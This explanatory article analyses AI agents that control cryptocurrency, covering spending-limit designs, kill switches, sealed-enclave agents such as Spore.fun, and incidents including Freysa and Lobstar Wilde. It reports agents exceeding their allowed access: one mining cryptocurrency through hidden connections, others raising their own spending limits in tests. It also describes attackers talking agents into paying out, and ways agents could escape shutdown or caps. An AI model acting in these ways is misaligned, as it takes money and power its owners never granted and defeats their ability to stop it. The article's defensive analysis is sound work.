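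Under the game's published rules, the first message cost $10, and each message raised the price of the next by 0.78 percent, up to a ceiling of $4,500. Seventy percent of each fee went into the prize pool. The first 481 messages failed. The 482nd, which cost about $420 by that formula, won 13.19 ETH, worth around $47,000.

One failure in 482 would be a good record for many kinds of work. It's a poor one for a lock, because the 481 refusals did not reduce the loss at all. Suppose that a message has a 1 in 500 chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of n messages does is

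1 − (1 − 1/500)^n

which is 63 percent for 500 messages and 98 percent for 2,000. The real odds were probably worse for the agent than this, since the messages were public and later players could learn from earlier failures. Freysa's players also had to pay for each attempt. An agent that reads replies on X gives strangers theirs for nothing.

Better models will refuse more often, and the models of 2026 are far better than those of 2024, so each message is less likely to succeed. But a single success still takes the whole balance unless something limits the amount. If the pool had been in a contract that released at most 1 percent a day, the winning message would have brought about $470 on the first day, and the organisers could have stepped in before the second. They had no reason to set such a limit, since they had built the game for somebody to win, but an operator with a treasury to protect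 does. The advice to "configure the character carefully" leaves that treasury protected only by the model's refusals, as Freysa's pool was.

### Lobstar Wilde: a mistake with nobody attacking

The agent Lobstar Wilde ran on neither framework but on OpenClaw, a program for running agents on one's own computer. Its case is still the clearest example of what can happen without a limit. The agent was supposed to tip somebody $100 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, but sent tokens worth $450,000, according to *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025, since updated), a position paper that cites CoinDesk and a post by Pash, the agent's developer.

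Marino and Juels add that the mistake raised the price of SOL by 32 percent. That's hard to believe, because SOL's total value is in the tens of billions of dollars. The tokens were more probably LOBSTAR, the agent's own memecoin. In that case the $450,000 is a quoted value, like that of Truth Terminal's wallet, and the recipient could have sold the tokens for only part of it.

Software that checks only the form of a payment cannot catch this. The recipient's address was real and the wallet had the tokens, so a transfer like it would also have passed the check in ElizaOS's sample code. That sample asks the model for the amount as a bare number of tokens, which allows another kind of error. For a $100 tip in a token priced at one cent, the model must calculate 10,000. If it adds three extra zeros, it writes 10 million, and the agent gives away $100,000.

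A per-payment limit would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's transfer, but only if it covered tokens. Coinbase gives the example of a rule that accepts Ethereum transactions of up to 1 ETH. A token transfer on Ethereum is a message to the token's contract that carries no ether, and the number of tokens is in the data field. A rule that checks only the amount of ether would allow the transfer, whatever the tokens are worth. To cap a tip in dollars, the operator needs a rule that accounts for both the number of tokens and their price, and memecoin prices are easy to move.

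### The case that cryptocurrency makes agents more dangerous

Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Stripe have products that let agents buy things through ordinary accounts, without cryptocurrency. Marino, of the University of Cambridge, and Juels, of Cornell Tech, therefore need to show that cryptocurrency adds something a card doesn't. They name four properties of blockchains and argue that these create three new routes to harm, which they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity.

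Marino and Juels call the first property sovereignty. Ordinary money has to pass through banks, which can halt a payment or freeze an account, and governments can order them to. A blockchain has no such intermediary. In their example, an operator tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The authorities could not ask a bank to close the scheme. They might also fail to notice less dramatic conduct, such as a harmful agent trading tokens in the normal way to pay for computing power.

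Immutability makes matters worse because it protects contracts as well as completed payments. In most cases nobody can delete a contract, so the pyramid scheme could keep collecting money after the agent that wrote it stopped running. Marino and Juels group both properties under "autonomy", meaning that the agent's actions are hard to stop or undo.

Their second route is through pseudonymity. Addresses have no names attached, so investigators may be unable to trace a harmful contract to the agent that made it and switch that agent off. They may not realise an agent is involved, since its transactions look like anyone else's. Researchers would then struggle to measure how much harm agents do.

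The last property is that smart contracts let strangers deal without trusting each other. A contract can hold a reward and pay it automatically when somebody meets its conditions. Marino and Juels fear that this would help an agent recruit accomplices, who would otherwise worry about being cheated and could hardly go to court. Honest suppliers, such as a firm that rents out processors, might serve an agent without knowing it. The argument depends on the contract being able to verify that its conditions have been met, which is easy for a payment on the same blockchain and much harder for an act in the physical world.

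Marino and Juels conclude that access to cryptocurrency should itself count as a "dangerous capability", AI developers' term for an ability that suggests a model could do great harm. They reason that an agent that can acquire cryptocurrency can acquire resources, which is a step towards copying itself onto other machines. Evaluators have already tested whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet as part of testing whether it could replicate.

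Marino and Juels acknowledge that exchanges can identify customers, stablecoin issuers can freeze balances, the public ledger helps investigators, and Ethereum's participants have rolled back the ledger at least once. They accept that these limits make the dangers milder, but point out that criminals still launder money through stablecoins that their issuers can freeze.

They propose spending limits, human co-signers and kill switches in contracts, applied only to agents so that other blockchain users will accept the controls. But if, as they argue, nobody can tell an agent's address from a person's, nobody can apply a rule to agents alone. Such controls can work when a cooperative developer builds them in from the start, but an agent that writes its own contract for a fraud has no reason to include a kill switch.

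### Automation or autonomy

Allen and colleagues, in their 2026 survey, distinguish two meanings of "autonomous". In AI, the word describes a system that acts on its own perception and learning instead of following a fixed program, which they call intelligence autonomy. On blockchains, it describes a program that outsiders can't tamper with, censor or shut down, which they call execution autonomy. They use the distinction to reject the claim, often advertised by companies that sell wallets for agents, that an agent which can earn and spend for itself is autonomous and can even "survive" on its own.

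A wallet lets an agent trade and pay without waiting for a person to approve each step. It doesn't make the model more intelligent, and the operator can still switch off the server on which the agent runs. Allen and colleagues add that this automation doesn't require a blockchain, because programs have long been able to use conventional financial services. The one real advantage they see in blockchains is that the network processes an agent's payments exactly as it does a person's.

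This is aimed at the wallet companies, though it could be read as a rebuttal of Marino and Juels, and Juels is one of the survey's two editors. The survey's summary lists "unstoppable autonomous agents" as a danger of combining AI agents with decentralisation. The two positions are consistent if the danger requires both a wallet, which removes the person who approves payments, and decentralised hosting, which removes the person who can shut the agent down. Marino and Juels similarly say that their pyramid schemer would be especially likely to stay active if it ran on a decentralised network.

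So far the incidents support the survey on who is in control. The people running Lobstar Wilde and Freysa could have switched them off, although Freysa's team was anonymous. Marino and Juels also cite an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that opened hidden network connections and began mining cryptocurrency without being told to. This is their best evidence that an agent can obtain cryptocurrency without being given a wallet, but the agent was running on its developers' machines, and the developers found out. Truth Terminal, which Marino and Juels present as the most famous agent of this kind, could not sign transactions from its own wallet.

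Where money is concerned, the incidents support Marino and Juels. Lobstar Wilde's operator could switch off the server, but that was no help once the tokens had left. The same was true of AIXBT, an agent that comments on crypto markets, after an attacker caused it to send him about $100,000 in ether. Immutability mattered in these cases, since a bank might have recovered some of the money, or at least have had somebody to ask. Pseudonymity mattered less, because the agents were fairly well known and people watched their wallets, though it does protect thieves. None of the incidents involved an agent that used a contract to hire strangers, so the argument about automaticity remains a forecast.

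How much money the off switch saves depends on how fast someone uses it. If a wallet holds a balance B and has no spending limit, an operator who notices a problem within a minute can still lose all of B. If a contract or co-signer limits the agent to L per day, and the operator takes T days to notice, the loss is at most about L × T. Lobstar Wilde's wallet lost $450,000, but with a limit of $500 a day and an operator who checked every other day, it would have lost about $1,000. Both the limit and the shutdown are necessary, because a daily limit on an agent that nobody ever stops only delays the loss of the full balance.

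Switching off the server also leaves the account unchanged. If an ElizaOS operator keeps the wallet's key in a settings file, anyone with a copy of that file can start a second agent that uses the same wallet.

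## Agent wallets with built-in limits from Coinbase, Circle and TON

Coinbase followed AgentKit with Agentic Wallets, whose standard settings include spending limits. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, offers a similar product called Agent Wallets. The developers of TON, a blockchain that began as a project of the messaging company Telegram, have published a third design. All three advertise self-custody or something close to it. Only TON's design is self-custodial in the sense that no company can block a signature, and it is the only one of the three without a spending limit.

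### Coinbase's Agentic Wallets

*Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026), which announced the product on 11 February 2026, promises customers "true self-custody". As with AgentKit's default wallet, the private keys stay in enclaves that Coinbase hosts. The wallet has separate caps on each transaction and each session, and Coinbase blocks payments that it considers high-risk. According to Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI*, the company also checks every transfer against the US government's sanctions lists before submitting it to the network.

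Coinbase can refuse a payment, and its claim that the wallet is non-custodial means only that Coinbase can't spend the money by itself. In its *FAQ*, Coinbase says the wallet is non-custodial because the customer controls it through an email login. The command-line documentation instead lists a "self-custody wallet controlled by the agent". Both descriptions are about who may request a signature from Coinbase's enclave.

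In the command-line version, the agent can send USDC to an address and trade tokens on Coinbase's Base network. In the version that plugs into chat programs such as Claude Desktop, it can pay only for online services that accept x402, a protocol for payments between programs. Only the owner can transfer money to other addresses, using the wallet's own window. The chat version would have prevented a mistake like Lobstar Wilde's, since the agent has no function for giving money to a stranger.

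The owner sets the limits in the same window. In Coinbase's example, the agent may spend up to $0.05 per payment and $5.00 per session, enough for a hundred payments of the maximum size. The agent can't change these limits, but anyone who can log in as the owner can.

A session cap is harder to interpret than a daily one, because the total it allows depends on the number of sessions. If each login starts a new session, a $5 cap allows $150 over 30 days for an owner who logs in every morning, but only $5 for one who logs in once a month.

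The agent has no key of its own to revoke, so an owner who wants to stop it can instead lower the caps or move the money to another address. Coinbase can also decline to sign.

### Circle's Agent Wallets

Circle uses multi-party signing, which splits the key into two shares and requires both for every signature. Circle says that the agent never has access to the shares, that the user keeps custody, and that Circle cannot move the money without the user's involvement.

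Circle hosts both of the computers that use the two shares, and the customer contributes a login rather than holding a share. The split still protects against a thief who breaks into one of the computers. It protects against Circle only if the computers really can't sign without the login, which an outsider would have trouble checking. Circle offers a stricter arrangement to developers who build their own products, in which the developer runs one of the two computers and approves each transaction there.

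The agent signs transactions within a session that the owner has opened. Circle built Agent Wallets on an older product for human users, which it warns in the documentation is "not designed for automated or backend-initiated transactions where no user is present". Every signature requires a logged-in user, so Agent Wallets use a long login. The owner enters an emailed code once, and Circle keeps the session open for 28 days unless a logout command ends it sooner. The agent may therefore make a payment almost four weeks after the owner last looked at the wallet.

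Circle limits an agent to moving 100 USDC per month unless the owner sets other limits, whereas an AgentKit wallet or an ElizaOS agent with a local key has no cap until somebody adds one. An owner who customizes Circle's limits must set one each per transaction, day, week and month, and each must be at least as large as the one before.

This nesting is useful because a daily cap alone allows a lot of spending over time. With a cap of $100 a day, an agent can spend $36,500 in a year. If the owner adds a monthly cap of $600, the agent can still spend $100 on a busy day, but its yearly total can't exceed $7,200.

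Owners can set a cap for one blockchain or a combined cap for all the Ethereum-compatible ones, and if both exist, the stricter one applies. Circle recommends the combined cap. Logging in creates wallets on every supported network, and Circle describes the default limit of 100 USDC as applying to a blockchain that has no other limit. If each network gets its own 100 USDC, an owner who relies on the default has allowed more than 100 USDC in total.

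The caps count only USDC and EURC, Circle's euro stablecoin, though the wallet can also hold ether and many other tokens. If a wallet holds 50 USDC and memecoins quoted at $5,000, the transfer limits cover only the 50 USDC. To restrict the rest, an owner can add an allowlist, which limits the contracts the agent can call, or a list of permitted recipients. An allowlist covers a single blockchain, so the owner has to repeat it on each one.

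Token approvals leave another gap. On Ethereum and similar networks, an approval lets a contract collect up to a set amount of a token from a wallet later, and exchanges that run as contracts commonly require one. Circle counts the whole approved amount against the cap when the agent grants the approval. But if the owner then lowers the cap, the contract can still collect the money on the blockchain without a request to Circle. Circle therefore advises customers to approve only what each contract needs.

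Raising a limit on a Circle wallet takes a second emailed code, so the owner's login controls the limit, as the owner's key does in a smart contract account. According to 24-ore's *Agjentët e inteligjencës artificiale i rritën vetë limitet e shpenzimeve kripto*, researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale reported in autumn 2026 that agents in controlled tests had raised their own limits on Circle's wallets without the owner's approval. Circle responded that its documentation tells users to enter the codes themselves.

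Circle can also decline to sign, and it screens all transfers for sanctions. As the issuer of USDC, it can freeze the token at any address, no matter who made the wallet.

### TON's agentic wallets

TON's design has no company between the agent and the network. TON's *Agentic wallet contracts* describes a smart contract that recognises two parties, an owner and an operator. The operator here is the agent, though elsewhere the word usually means the person running the agent.

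The agent's software creates a key pair and stores the private key on its own machine. The owner then creates the wallet contract from an ordinary TON wallet, supplying the agent's public key and the owner's address. The contract checks that this transaction came from the owner's address. If it didn't, the wallet stays uninitialised and block explorers don't list it, so a stranger can't create wallets in somebody else's name. If it did, the agent receives the new wallet's address and can sign payments from it. The contract also stores a counter that prevents anyone from resubmitting an old signed payment.

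The agent's key works only for this wallet, so the owner's main wallet is safe even if the agent leaks the key or behaves badly. The owner can withdraw the wallet's contents at any time, replace the agent's key with a new one, or set the key to zero, which stops the agent from signing anything.

However, the agent has complete control of the balance in its own wallet. TON's developers describe no cap per payment or per day and advise owners to put in only what they are willing to risk. The effective limit is the balance, and the owner can't keep it low just by depositing little, because anyone who knows the address can send money to the wallet. If the owner deposits $50 and someone else sends $5,000, the agent can spend $5,050 in one transaction.

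At that point, the owner's only protection is to set the key to zero, but that takes a blockchain transaction, and the agent can send its own payment first. The contracts are also an unaudited preview, and TON's developers tell people to experiment with them only on a test network, where the money is not real.

### What a contract checks before it pays

Polygon, another blockchain network, offers a smart contract wallet that has a spending limit as well as an owner and an agent. The owner sets a cap for each token when creating the wallet (50 USDC in Polygon's example) and approves a session that lasts six months.

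The usual tool is a session key. Alchemy's *Agent wallets* (2026), from a company that sells the infrastructure for such keys, gives enough detail to follow one from start to finish:

1. The agent receives a new key pair, which is the session key. It is worthless so far, because no account recognises it.
2. The owner signs one message with the owner's key. The message names the session key and lists its permissions, for example to spend up to 100 USDC and to call one particular contract, until a certain time.
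3. The agent prepares a payment and signs it with the session key. The owner doesn't have to be online.
4. The account's code checks the request against the permissions, and pays only if it passes.

The check in the last step can be written out. Let L be the cap, s the amount the session key has already spent, and a the amount it now wants to pay. The code verifies that the signature belongs to the session key, that the session has not expired, and that the permissions cover the token and the contract. Then it tests whether

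s + a ≤ L

If the agent has spent 85 of its 100 USDC and asks for 20, the sum is 105 and the payment fails. If it asks for 15, the sum is exactly 100, so the code pays and sets s to 100, and every later request fails. The network processes transactions one after another, and the code updates s in the same step as the payment, so an agent can't spend the last 15 USDC twice by sending two requests at once.

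A cap of this kind is a fixed allowance. With a 100 USDC cap and a 24-hour expiry, the agent can spend 100 USDC in total, and the next day it can spend nothing until the owner signs again. A daily limit needs an extra rule that resets s to zero at the start of each day. The fixed allowance is safer because an owner who forgets about the agent loses at most 100 USDC, but a person has to renew it.

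The extra rule also has to define a day. If the count resets at midnight, the agent can spend 100 USDC at 23:59 and another 100 at 00:01. A rolling limit avoids this by counting all spending in the preceding 24 hours, but the contract has to store more data, which raises fees.

Only the owner's key can grant a larger allowance, unless the owner has already given another key too many permissions. Alchemy offers a permission called "root", which allows everything and which the company describes as very dangerous. A session key with root permission can in effect do whatever the owner's key can.

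Alchemy's main complaint about limits on the blockchain is that they make it slow to cut off an agent's access. Removing a session key requires a transaction, and the agent can keep acting until the network processes it. If a company's server checks each request before signing, the company can cancel access at once. Alchemy concedes that a compromised agent has a harder time getting around rules enforced by the blockchain. It recommends a server check as the main off switch, with rules on the blockchain as a second line of defence.

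The delay matters little for an agent with a cap, because the agent can't spend more than the rest of its allowance before the cancellation takes effect. With Alchemy's own products, customers have to choose between a cap and an instant off switch. Sessions that customers can cancel instantly have an expiry date, a list of permitted actions and a required maximum on x402 payments. But for a real spending cap, Alchemy directs customers to its session keys, which take a transaction to remove.

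### Agent Controls on a Coinbase trading account

Coinbase has a second product for agents, which it does not describe as self-custodial. Coinbase for Agents, launched in June 2026, connects an AI program such as ChatGPT or Claude to the customer's ordinary exchange account. Coinbase compared this to giving the agent a gift card instead of a bank account, and promised that customers would soon be able to set exact limits. It announced those limits, called Agent Controls, on 11 November, as PYMNTS reported in *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026).

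Coinbase holds all the keys to such an account, and the agent only asks it to place orders. The customer can set a maximum value for each order and another for all orders in a rolling 24 hours. A third control, auto-stop, halts the agent after the portfolio has lost a chosen percentage. According to The Paypers, the customer changes these settings in the Coinbase app or on its website, using a password and two-factor authentication. Coinbase's servers enforce the limits, so the agent can't get past them by ignoring its instructions.

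Coinbase applies no cap unless the customer sets one, and a cap of zero pauses the agent's orders completely. Coinbase estimates an order's value when it is submitted, so a market order can cost slightly more than the cap. The caps don't cover closing a position, converting between currencies or transferring funds between the customer's own portfolios.

An order limit restricts how much an agent trades, which only loosely limits how much it loses. A $1,000 purchase of a memecoin that falls by 90 percent loses the customer $900, and a $1,000 purchase of a stablecoin loses almost nothing, yet both count equally toward the limit. Auto-stop is closer to a limit on losses. With a threshold of 5 percent, an agent with a $1,000 portfolio has to stop once the value falls below $950. But Coinbase describes this as a halt on placing trades, so the agent's existing holdings can keep losing value.

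The stronger protection is that the agent has no tool for withdrawing money, so it can trade badly but can't send the account's contents to a stranger. The only payments it can make are of up to 5 USDC each, to a few approved data providers such as the blockchain analysts Arkham and Nansen. Coinbase warns that its servers don't enforce a research budget that the user sets by instructing the agent.

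Whether a person approves each trade depends on which AI program is connected. In Coinbase's tests, Claude showed a preview and asked for confirmation before it placed an order, while ChatGPT placed the order in one turn. To disconnect an agent, the customer revokes its connection in the account's security settings, since deleting the chat doesn't end its access.

| Design | Who can sign | Who sets the limit | Who can raise it | Who can cut the agent off |
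|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase Agentic Wallet | Coinbase's enclave, when the agent or owner asks | The owner | Anyone who can log in as the owner | The owner, by lowering the caps or moving the money; Coinbase, by declining to sign |
| Circle Agent Wallet | Circle's two computers, while the owner's session is open | Circle at first, then the owner | Anyone who can log in as the owner and enter the second code | The owner, by ending the session; Circle, by declining to sign |
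| TON agentic wallet | The agent; the owner can withdraw | Nobody; the balance is the limit | Anyone who sends the wallet money | The owner, by replacing or zeroing the agent's key |
| Smart contract account with a session key | The agent, within the cap; the owner, without one | The owner | The owner | The owner, with a transaction |
| Coinbase account with Agent Controls | Coinbase | The account holder | The account holder | The account holder, in the security settings; Coinbase |

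### A $100 limit and a $5,000 gift

Suppose an agent's wallet has a spending limit of $100 a day, and someone gives the agent $5,000 in USDC. The limit applies to payments out of the wallet, so the gift arrives in full. The agent needs at least 50 days to spend it, and if it spends nothing, it still has $5,000 a year later.

A spending limit can even make an agent richer. If a wallet starts with H dollars and receives g dollars a day, and the agent can spend at most L dollars a day, then after t days it contains at least

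H + (g − L)t

dollars. The limit guarantees a minimum balance and sets no maximum. An agent that earns $300 a day and can spend only $100 will accumulate at least $73,000 in a year, whatever it wants to do with the money.

An owner who wants to cap the wallet's balance has to withdraw the surplus, and the spending limit gives the owner time to do so. Suppose the owner wants no more than $500 in the wallet and checks it once a week. By the first check after the gift, the agent can have spent at most $700, so at least $4,300 remains, and the owner can withdraw everything above $500. The owner of TON's wallet can also withdraw funds, but the agent could have spent all $5,000 before the check. A contract could also calculate the surplus and send it to the owner, but somebody would still have to trigger it, because an ordinary token transfer on Ethereum doesn't run the receiving account's code.

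These limits apply to one wallet, and an agent may have others. Suppose the agent earns $80 a day by selling research and has its customers pay into a second account that it created itself. After 30 days the second account contains $2,400, which the agent can spend in a single payment. The first wallet's contract, or the server of the company that signs for it, enforces the limit, and neither is involved when customers pay another address. A list of approved recipients would prevent the agent from moving the $5,000 gift to the second account at $100 a day, but it wouldn't prevent customers from paying into that account directly.

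A wallet's daily limit caps an agent's total spending only if the agent has no other money it can use. If it can use several wallets, and each has a limit, the most it can spend in a day is the sum of those limits. If one wallet has no limit, the agent can also spend everything in it. For the cap to hold, the limits must cover every token in the wallets, and the agent must not have the login or key that raises them.

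Whether an agent meets the condition depends mostly on its other tools. A shop's chatbot that can only request refunds from one wallet meets it, because the chatbot can't create an account or sign for one. An agent that can run programs on a computer with an internet connection generally doesn't, since it can create a key in a moment without anyone's permission. Coinbase and Circle both offer their wallets as command-line tools, which are convenient for that sort of agent. The trading account has the same weakness, even though its money can leave only through small purchases of data, because Coinbase controls what the agent does with that account but not a wallet the same program has elsewhere.

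## Spore.fun: agents whose keys are sealed in hardware

Someone can disable the agent's key in each of the wallets from Coinbase, Circle and TON. Other developers have tried to remove that control, so that even whoever launches an agent can't take its money or sign in its name. They use an enclave, a protected part of a processor that hides a running program's memory from the rest of the machine. The best-documented trial is Spore.fun, an experiment that began in December 2024 with agents that issued their own tokens and paid for their own servers.

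On an ordinary computer, the administrator can read any program's memory, including any private key stored there. An enclave prevents the administrator and the operating system from reading the memory of programs running inside it. If a program in the enclave generates its own random key and never sends it out, no person ever sees the key.

Remote attestation gives outsiders a reason to believe this. The processor hashes the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that its manufacturer, such as Intel, has certified. The program can add a short message to the signed statement, such as the address of the wallet it has just created. Anyone with the published source code can then build the program, hash it and compare the two hashes, which would differ if even one line of code had been changed. If the hashes match and the signature is genuine, the published program created that address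 on a real chip from that manufacturer.

Attestation doesn't show that the program is safe or honest, so a reader has to judge that from the code. It also can't keep the program running. Allen and colleagues separate three guarantees that a computer can offer: secrets stay secret, programs run unaltered, and the system stays available. An enclave offers the first two, but the machine's owner can still switch it off. A public blockchain offers the last two but can't keep a private key secret, because everything on it is public. If an agent runs in an enclave and keeps its money on a blockchain, the machine's owner can stop the program but not the ledger.

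### tee_hee_he and the seven-day window

On 29 October 2024, a team from the AI company Nous Research and the Ethereum software developers Teleport and Flashbots launched @tee_hee_he, a chatbot on X. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* explains that the team was responding to Truth Terminal, whose creator had its password and key and could not deliberately forget them.

The wallet was the easy part. The program generated an Ethereum key in the enclave, and its code never passed the key to an outside service. The X account was harder, because it had started out in human hands. The handover went as follows:

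1. The developers gave the program the login for an email account whose provider allows accounts with no recovery method. The program checked that there was none and set a new password.
2. The program logged in to X, changed that password too, and linked the account to the email address. It then deleted any phone number, connected apps and open sessions.
3. It obtained a token that let it post without using the password, and began to post every 30 minutes.

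The program produced its attestation, which included the X username, only after it had reset the account's password. Anyone who saw a valid attestation with that username therefore knew that the developers no longer had the login.

Seven days after launch, the program was to print the X account's login details to a log that the developers could read, so that they could recover the account or pass it to another agent. If the enclave worked as intended, nobody could change that date. Nous Research does not mention a similar release for the wallet's key.

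The developers also kept the power to "pull the power plug" on the single machine that ran the bot. That would have stopped the posts, but because the key was sealed, it would not have given the developers the ether. If the machine had the only copy of the key, nobody could ever have spent the ether again.

The bot's text came from a model outside the enclave, which it reached through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many suppliers. Nous Research acknowledges that it had to trust OpenRouter to run the requests faithfully. Somebody at OpenRouter could have altered the bot's replies without touching the sealed program, or cut the bot off. About an hour and a half after the bot's launch, a stranger tried to profit from it by minting a memecoin called TEE. According to Phala's *truth of AI Agent*, neither the bot nor its makers were involved.

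### The rules of Spore.fun

Phala runs a network of servers with enclaves and had supplied software for tee_hee_he. A Phala team led by Marvin Tong launched Spore.fun on 25 December 2024 and advertised it as a "Hunger Games for AI agents". Most of what outsiders know about the results comes from *Spore in the Wild* (2025) by Hu and Rong, who study artificial life, the attempt to make programs that reproduce and evolve. They collected 17,214 posts by the first agent between January and April 2025, traced transactions on Solana, and interviewed two of the core developers. Much of their explanation of why things happened comes from the developers.

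Every agent ran on ElizaOS inside one of Phala's enclaves, and its life went through the same stages:

1. The agent issued a memecoin on Pump.fun, the site on which GOAT began. According to the crypto journalist 0xjs, a new agent kept 10 percent of the tokens and gave 5 percent to its parent.
2. It set up an X account from inside the enclave and posted to attract buyers.
3. It paid rent for its server from its own treasury.
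4. If the token's valuation (its market capitalization) reached $500,000, the agent could reproduce. It sold tokens worth 10 SOL to pay for this, created a wallet and a token for the child, and copied its own settings with random changes, for example to how often it posted.
5. If the token did not reach the threshold in time (Hu and Rong give 14 days as an example), the agent shut itself down and the remaining money went to a common treasury.

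A token can reach a valuation of $500,000 with much less money than that from buyers. Suppose a token starts in a constant-product pool, the design that applied to Truth Terminal's memecoins, with all billion tokens on one side and a notional $20,000 on the other. The valuation is then $20,000. If buyers take 800 million tokens, 200 million remain, and the dollar side rises to $100,000 because the product of the two amounts stays the same. The price is now $100,000 divided by 200 million, or $0.0005, which puts the valuation at $500,000. Buyers have paid $80,000. To reproduce, an agent therefore had to attract only a fairly small crowd of speculators, but quickly.

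### Fourteen agents, one survivor

The first agent had two children, which the project named Adam and Eve. Six agents followed in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth, for a total of 14. On 18 May 2025, less than five months after the first agent issued its token, it was the only one still running.

Hu and Rong report that its token was valued at $1.1 million and that its wallet held $114,072. They give no financial accounts for the other 13 agents, though they say that speculators put large sums into Adam's and Eve's tokens almost as soon as the tokens existed. One developer recalled that the market was "so hot". People who bought that quickly could hardly have had time to judge the agents themselves.

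The founder's balance was probably worth less than it looked. If the founder had kept 10 percent of its own tokens, as the published rules required of new agents, that share alone was worth $110,000 at the quoted price. Nearly everything in the wallet would then have been its own memecoin, which it could not have sold all at once for anything close to that sum. FXEmpire's *Spore (SPORE)* shows a price of $0.00007495 on 9 November 2025. Assuming the billion tokens usual on Pump.fun, that price values all the tokens at about $75,000, which is 93 percent below the level in May, and a 10 percent share at about $7,500.

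Hu and Rong don't record how each agent ended, but they describe sniping as the main cause of early deaths. Every launch drew on a wallet that anybody could watch on the public ledger. Bots watched these wallets, and when a parent launched a child's token, they bought up the first tokens in the same block. In a constant-product pool, a bot that takes half the tokens raises the price to four times its opening level, because the pool now holds half as many tokens and twice as many dollars. If someone buys at that price and the bot then sells, the price falls back to where it started, and the buyer loses about three quarters of the purchase. A token that crashes like this on its first day has little chance of reaching $500,000 within two weeks.

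Births fell from six to four to one over the last three generations, so there is no sign that natural selection was making the agents better at surviving. Hu and Rong concede that the run was too short to show the open-ended evolution they were looking for.

### What people did to keep the agents going

The project's motto was "AI must be created only by AI", and its rules limited people to watching, trading tokens and voting. But the developers intervened several times. After snipers wiped out an early batch of agents, the developers hurriedly rewrote the launch routine so that a parent spread its money over seven candidate tokens and kept the one that snipers had affected least. Ordinary buyers of the other six complained that this was a fraud announced in advance. The next version created candidates one at a time, dropped any with suspicious early trading, and published a token's address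 only once its buyers looked genuine. Hu and Rong call these interventions crucial to the survival of later generations.

If people could change the program that the agents ran, the agents were less sealed than the description suggests. For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed 13 people who build or study such agents. One of them said that a single key, a group of signers or a vote on a blockchain can control updates to a sealed agent. Whoever controls updates could install a version that sends the agent's money elsewhere, perhaps without needing the agent's own key. Outsiders would see that the hash had changed, but possibly only after the money had gone. Hu and Rong describe the patches to Spore.fun without explaining who had to approve them.

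The developers also turned the agents' posts into policy. They had proposed adding "community DNA", settings suggested by the public, to the next generation. Adam's posts on X opposed any human features in its line, while Eve's supported them. Tong then wrote a memo titled "Adam-left / Eve-right", under which Adam's descendants would launch without protection against snipers and Eve's would accept the public's proposals. The two agents had started from identical code. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' separate memories and the randomness of language models, and warn against reading it as a conscious choice.

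The enclave did not protect those memories from public influence. It stored every reply and mention an agent received, and these affected what the agent wrote later. Trolls found that an agent would start repeating an insult if they sent it often enough.

### Who could have stopped an agent

Hu and Rong write that the developers had a "kill switch" that let them end any agent at will. Several other parties also had some power over the agents, though none is known to have used it.

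| Party | What the agents needed from it | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| The developers | The program and its patches | End any agent |
| Phala, as host | Servers with enclaves | Switch off the machine or refuse to rent it |
| The enclave's maker, such as Intel | A sound chip and certificates for attestation | Withdraw the certificates, so that outsiders could no longer verify the program |
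| The model supplier | The text of every post and decision | Ban the account, if the agent used a model over the internet |
| Pump.fun | A place to launch tokens | Refuse new launches, though not cancel tokens already on the ledger |
| X | An audience of buyers | Suspend or throttle the account |

Phala was both the developer and the host, so it could have ended the experiment without anyone else's cooperation. An independent host would have had less reason to end it, or to keep a failing agent running.

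A model supplier's power over an agent depends on where the model runs. Hu and colleagues point out that an agent that uses a company's model over the internet stops as soon as the company bans its account or retires the model. Developers can avoid this by running a model that anyone may download inside an enclave. According to Hu and Rong, Spore.fun ran its language model in Phala's enclaves, which would have removed the supplier's power to stop the agents, but all the agents used one model and so shared its weaknesses.

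X perhaps had more practical control over the agents than anyone except Phala, because an agent that lost its account would have lost its means of finding buyers for its token. X limits every account to 2,400 posts a day and requires a verified phone number from accounts that use its developer tools, and in April 2025 it adopted a policy against inauthentic accounts. The first agent averaged roughly 140 posts a day, far below the limit, and Hu and Rong mention no suspension.

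Of the parties in the table, only the developers could have taken SOL out of an agent's wallet without the key, and only if they could install a new version of the program. No outside party had to act, because the agents depended on speculators, who lost interest.

### How an enclave can fail

According to Algithami, the security of a sealed key depends on the isolation of the enclave, the attestation, and the correctness of the code inside. Any of these can fail, and a failure could let someone take an agent's money without warning.

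Isolation depends on the chip. Security researchers have repeatedly found flaws that let an attacker read secrets from enclaves, some using software on the same machine and others requiring physical access to the hardware. Physical attacks are a particular problem here because the host, one of the people the enclave is supposed to keep out, has the easiest access to the machine. Attestation includes the state of the machine's low-level software, so an outsider can reject a chip that lacks the latest fixes. But this works only against known flaws, and a later fix doesn't help an agent whose key an attacker has already copied.

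Attestation is most useful when the code is public. Allen and colleagues note that an agent with secret code can prove that a particular program ran unaltered, but outsiders can't learn from this proof what the program does. One proposal is for a language model to inspect the secret code inside an enclave and publish a score tied to the code's hash. Allen and colleagues list as an open question whether such an audit would catch code written to deceive it.

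Even a perfect enclave runs a bad program exactly as written, including one that pays anyone who persuades it. In the interviews, one developer said the arrangement appeals to investors because the agent holds the keys, "so it won't be dumped", meaning no person can suddenly sell all its tokens. The agent can still sell them if its program or model triggers a sale, and Spore.fun's rules required a parent to sell some.

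However, an enclave can be a good place for a limit. Algithami describes signing services in which the sealed program signs a payment only if it passes the rules, so nobody can get a signature without the check. A developer could cap holdings the same way, for example by having the program send everything above $10,000 to a named charity each night. If nobody could update the program, neither the developer nor the model could stop the transfers. The cap would still cover only that program's wallets. Spore.fun had a similar rule for failed agents, whose remaining money went to the common treasury, but Hu and Rong describe no cap on what a successful agent could own or spend.

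### Whether anything here was unstoppable

Allen and colleagues define "unstoppable autonomous agents" as agents "that cannot be shut down". They may also have wallets, social media accounts and other tools, but the definition doesn't require these. According to the survey, one could arise if somebody deliberately deploys an agent to persist, perhaps with bad intentions, or if an agent built to provide a service escapes its restrictions and copies itself.

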